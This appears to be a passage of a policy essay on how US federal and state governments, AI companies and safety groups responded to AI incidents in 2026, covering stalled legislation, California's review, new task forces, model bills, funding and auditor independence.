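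Any of these bills will be hard to enact. From January, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end a debate, and at least 259 House seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto. Some Republicans are interested, including Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and told reporters he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk. Committee chairs are already arguing about who should control the issue. An unrelated scandal over whether restricted Nvidia chips reached China is also taking up much of Congress's attention to AI.

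### States have moved faster

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a review in September and published its recommendations on 18 November. They would let the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, require independent safety tests, and limit the use of AI to design its successors. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. In the same week, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. The recommendations still need legislation, though Newsom has also sped up two new laws on auditors.

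Some state laws did not result from the incidents. California's requirement that large developers publish safety plans took effect in January 2026, according to Tam's summary of the rules in *United States*. New York's law starts in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. California could build on this earlier work after July, much as CEPI's existing contracts helped when the new coronavirus appeared.

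The first test therefore partly supports Soares. Five months after the breach, the federal government had no new binding law, and the president was relying on companies to police themselves. But officials had not ignored the warning, and politicians were discussing measures that would have seemed extreme a year earlier. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. Soares came to support such a ban too, in a 2025 book with Yudkowsky that appealed directly to the public and governments.

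### Did the earlier warners benefit?

The main federal posts went to other people. Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). The Justice Department set up its own task force under two officials who report to the attorney general (Engadget, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). Trump chose people he knew, as Biden's officials had in 2021, but Biden's officials chose pandemic specialists, while Trump's choices were not specialists in AI safety.

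Clayton's group was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Independent safety researchers could count as a public interest group, but the administration has publicised its meeting with the companies. The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus also plans to rely on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies when something goes wrong.

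California chose advisers from a wider range of backgrounds but still preferred people with conventional credentials. The four were Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under Biden; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the federal AI Safety Institute; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive who had also worked in the White House. The choice of Reich and Hadfield suggests that AI safety work has become a respectable qualification. But both also held senior university posts, so their selection fits the pandemic pattern of governments turning to established experts.

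Among people who warn about AI risk, the heads of AI companies have the best access to politicians. In October Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block a model that might kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed it with a longer set of proposals on 30 November. He has warned about AI for years, but politicians would want to hear from the head of such a large company even if he hadn't.

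Independent groups have had to work harder to be heard. The Future of Life Institute, which Krakovna co-founded and which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, published a model bill on 4 December. The bill, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, would require independent safety tests and ban the most dangerous systems. Anyone can publish a model bill, so publishing one shows the institute's ambition more than its influence. There is better evidence of influence in California, where the state senate took testimony in October from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

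Money arrived after the breach, including large AI grants from Coefficient Giving in August 2026. But Coefficient Giving's AI spending was already growing fast, so the incidents may have had little effect on the grants. No government has announced large new grants to the groups that gave the early warnings.

The auditing rules could change this by giving METR and similar groups a formal role. All six companies in the White House accord are supposed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and these groups are plausible candidates. If hired, they would depend on the companies they had warned about. Rif Saurous of METR told the California senators that auditors already feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the work continues. The governor's panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies.
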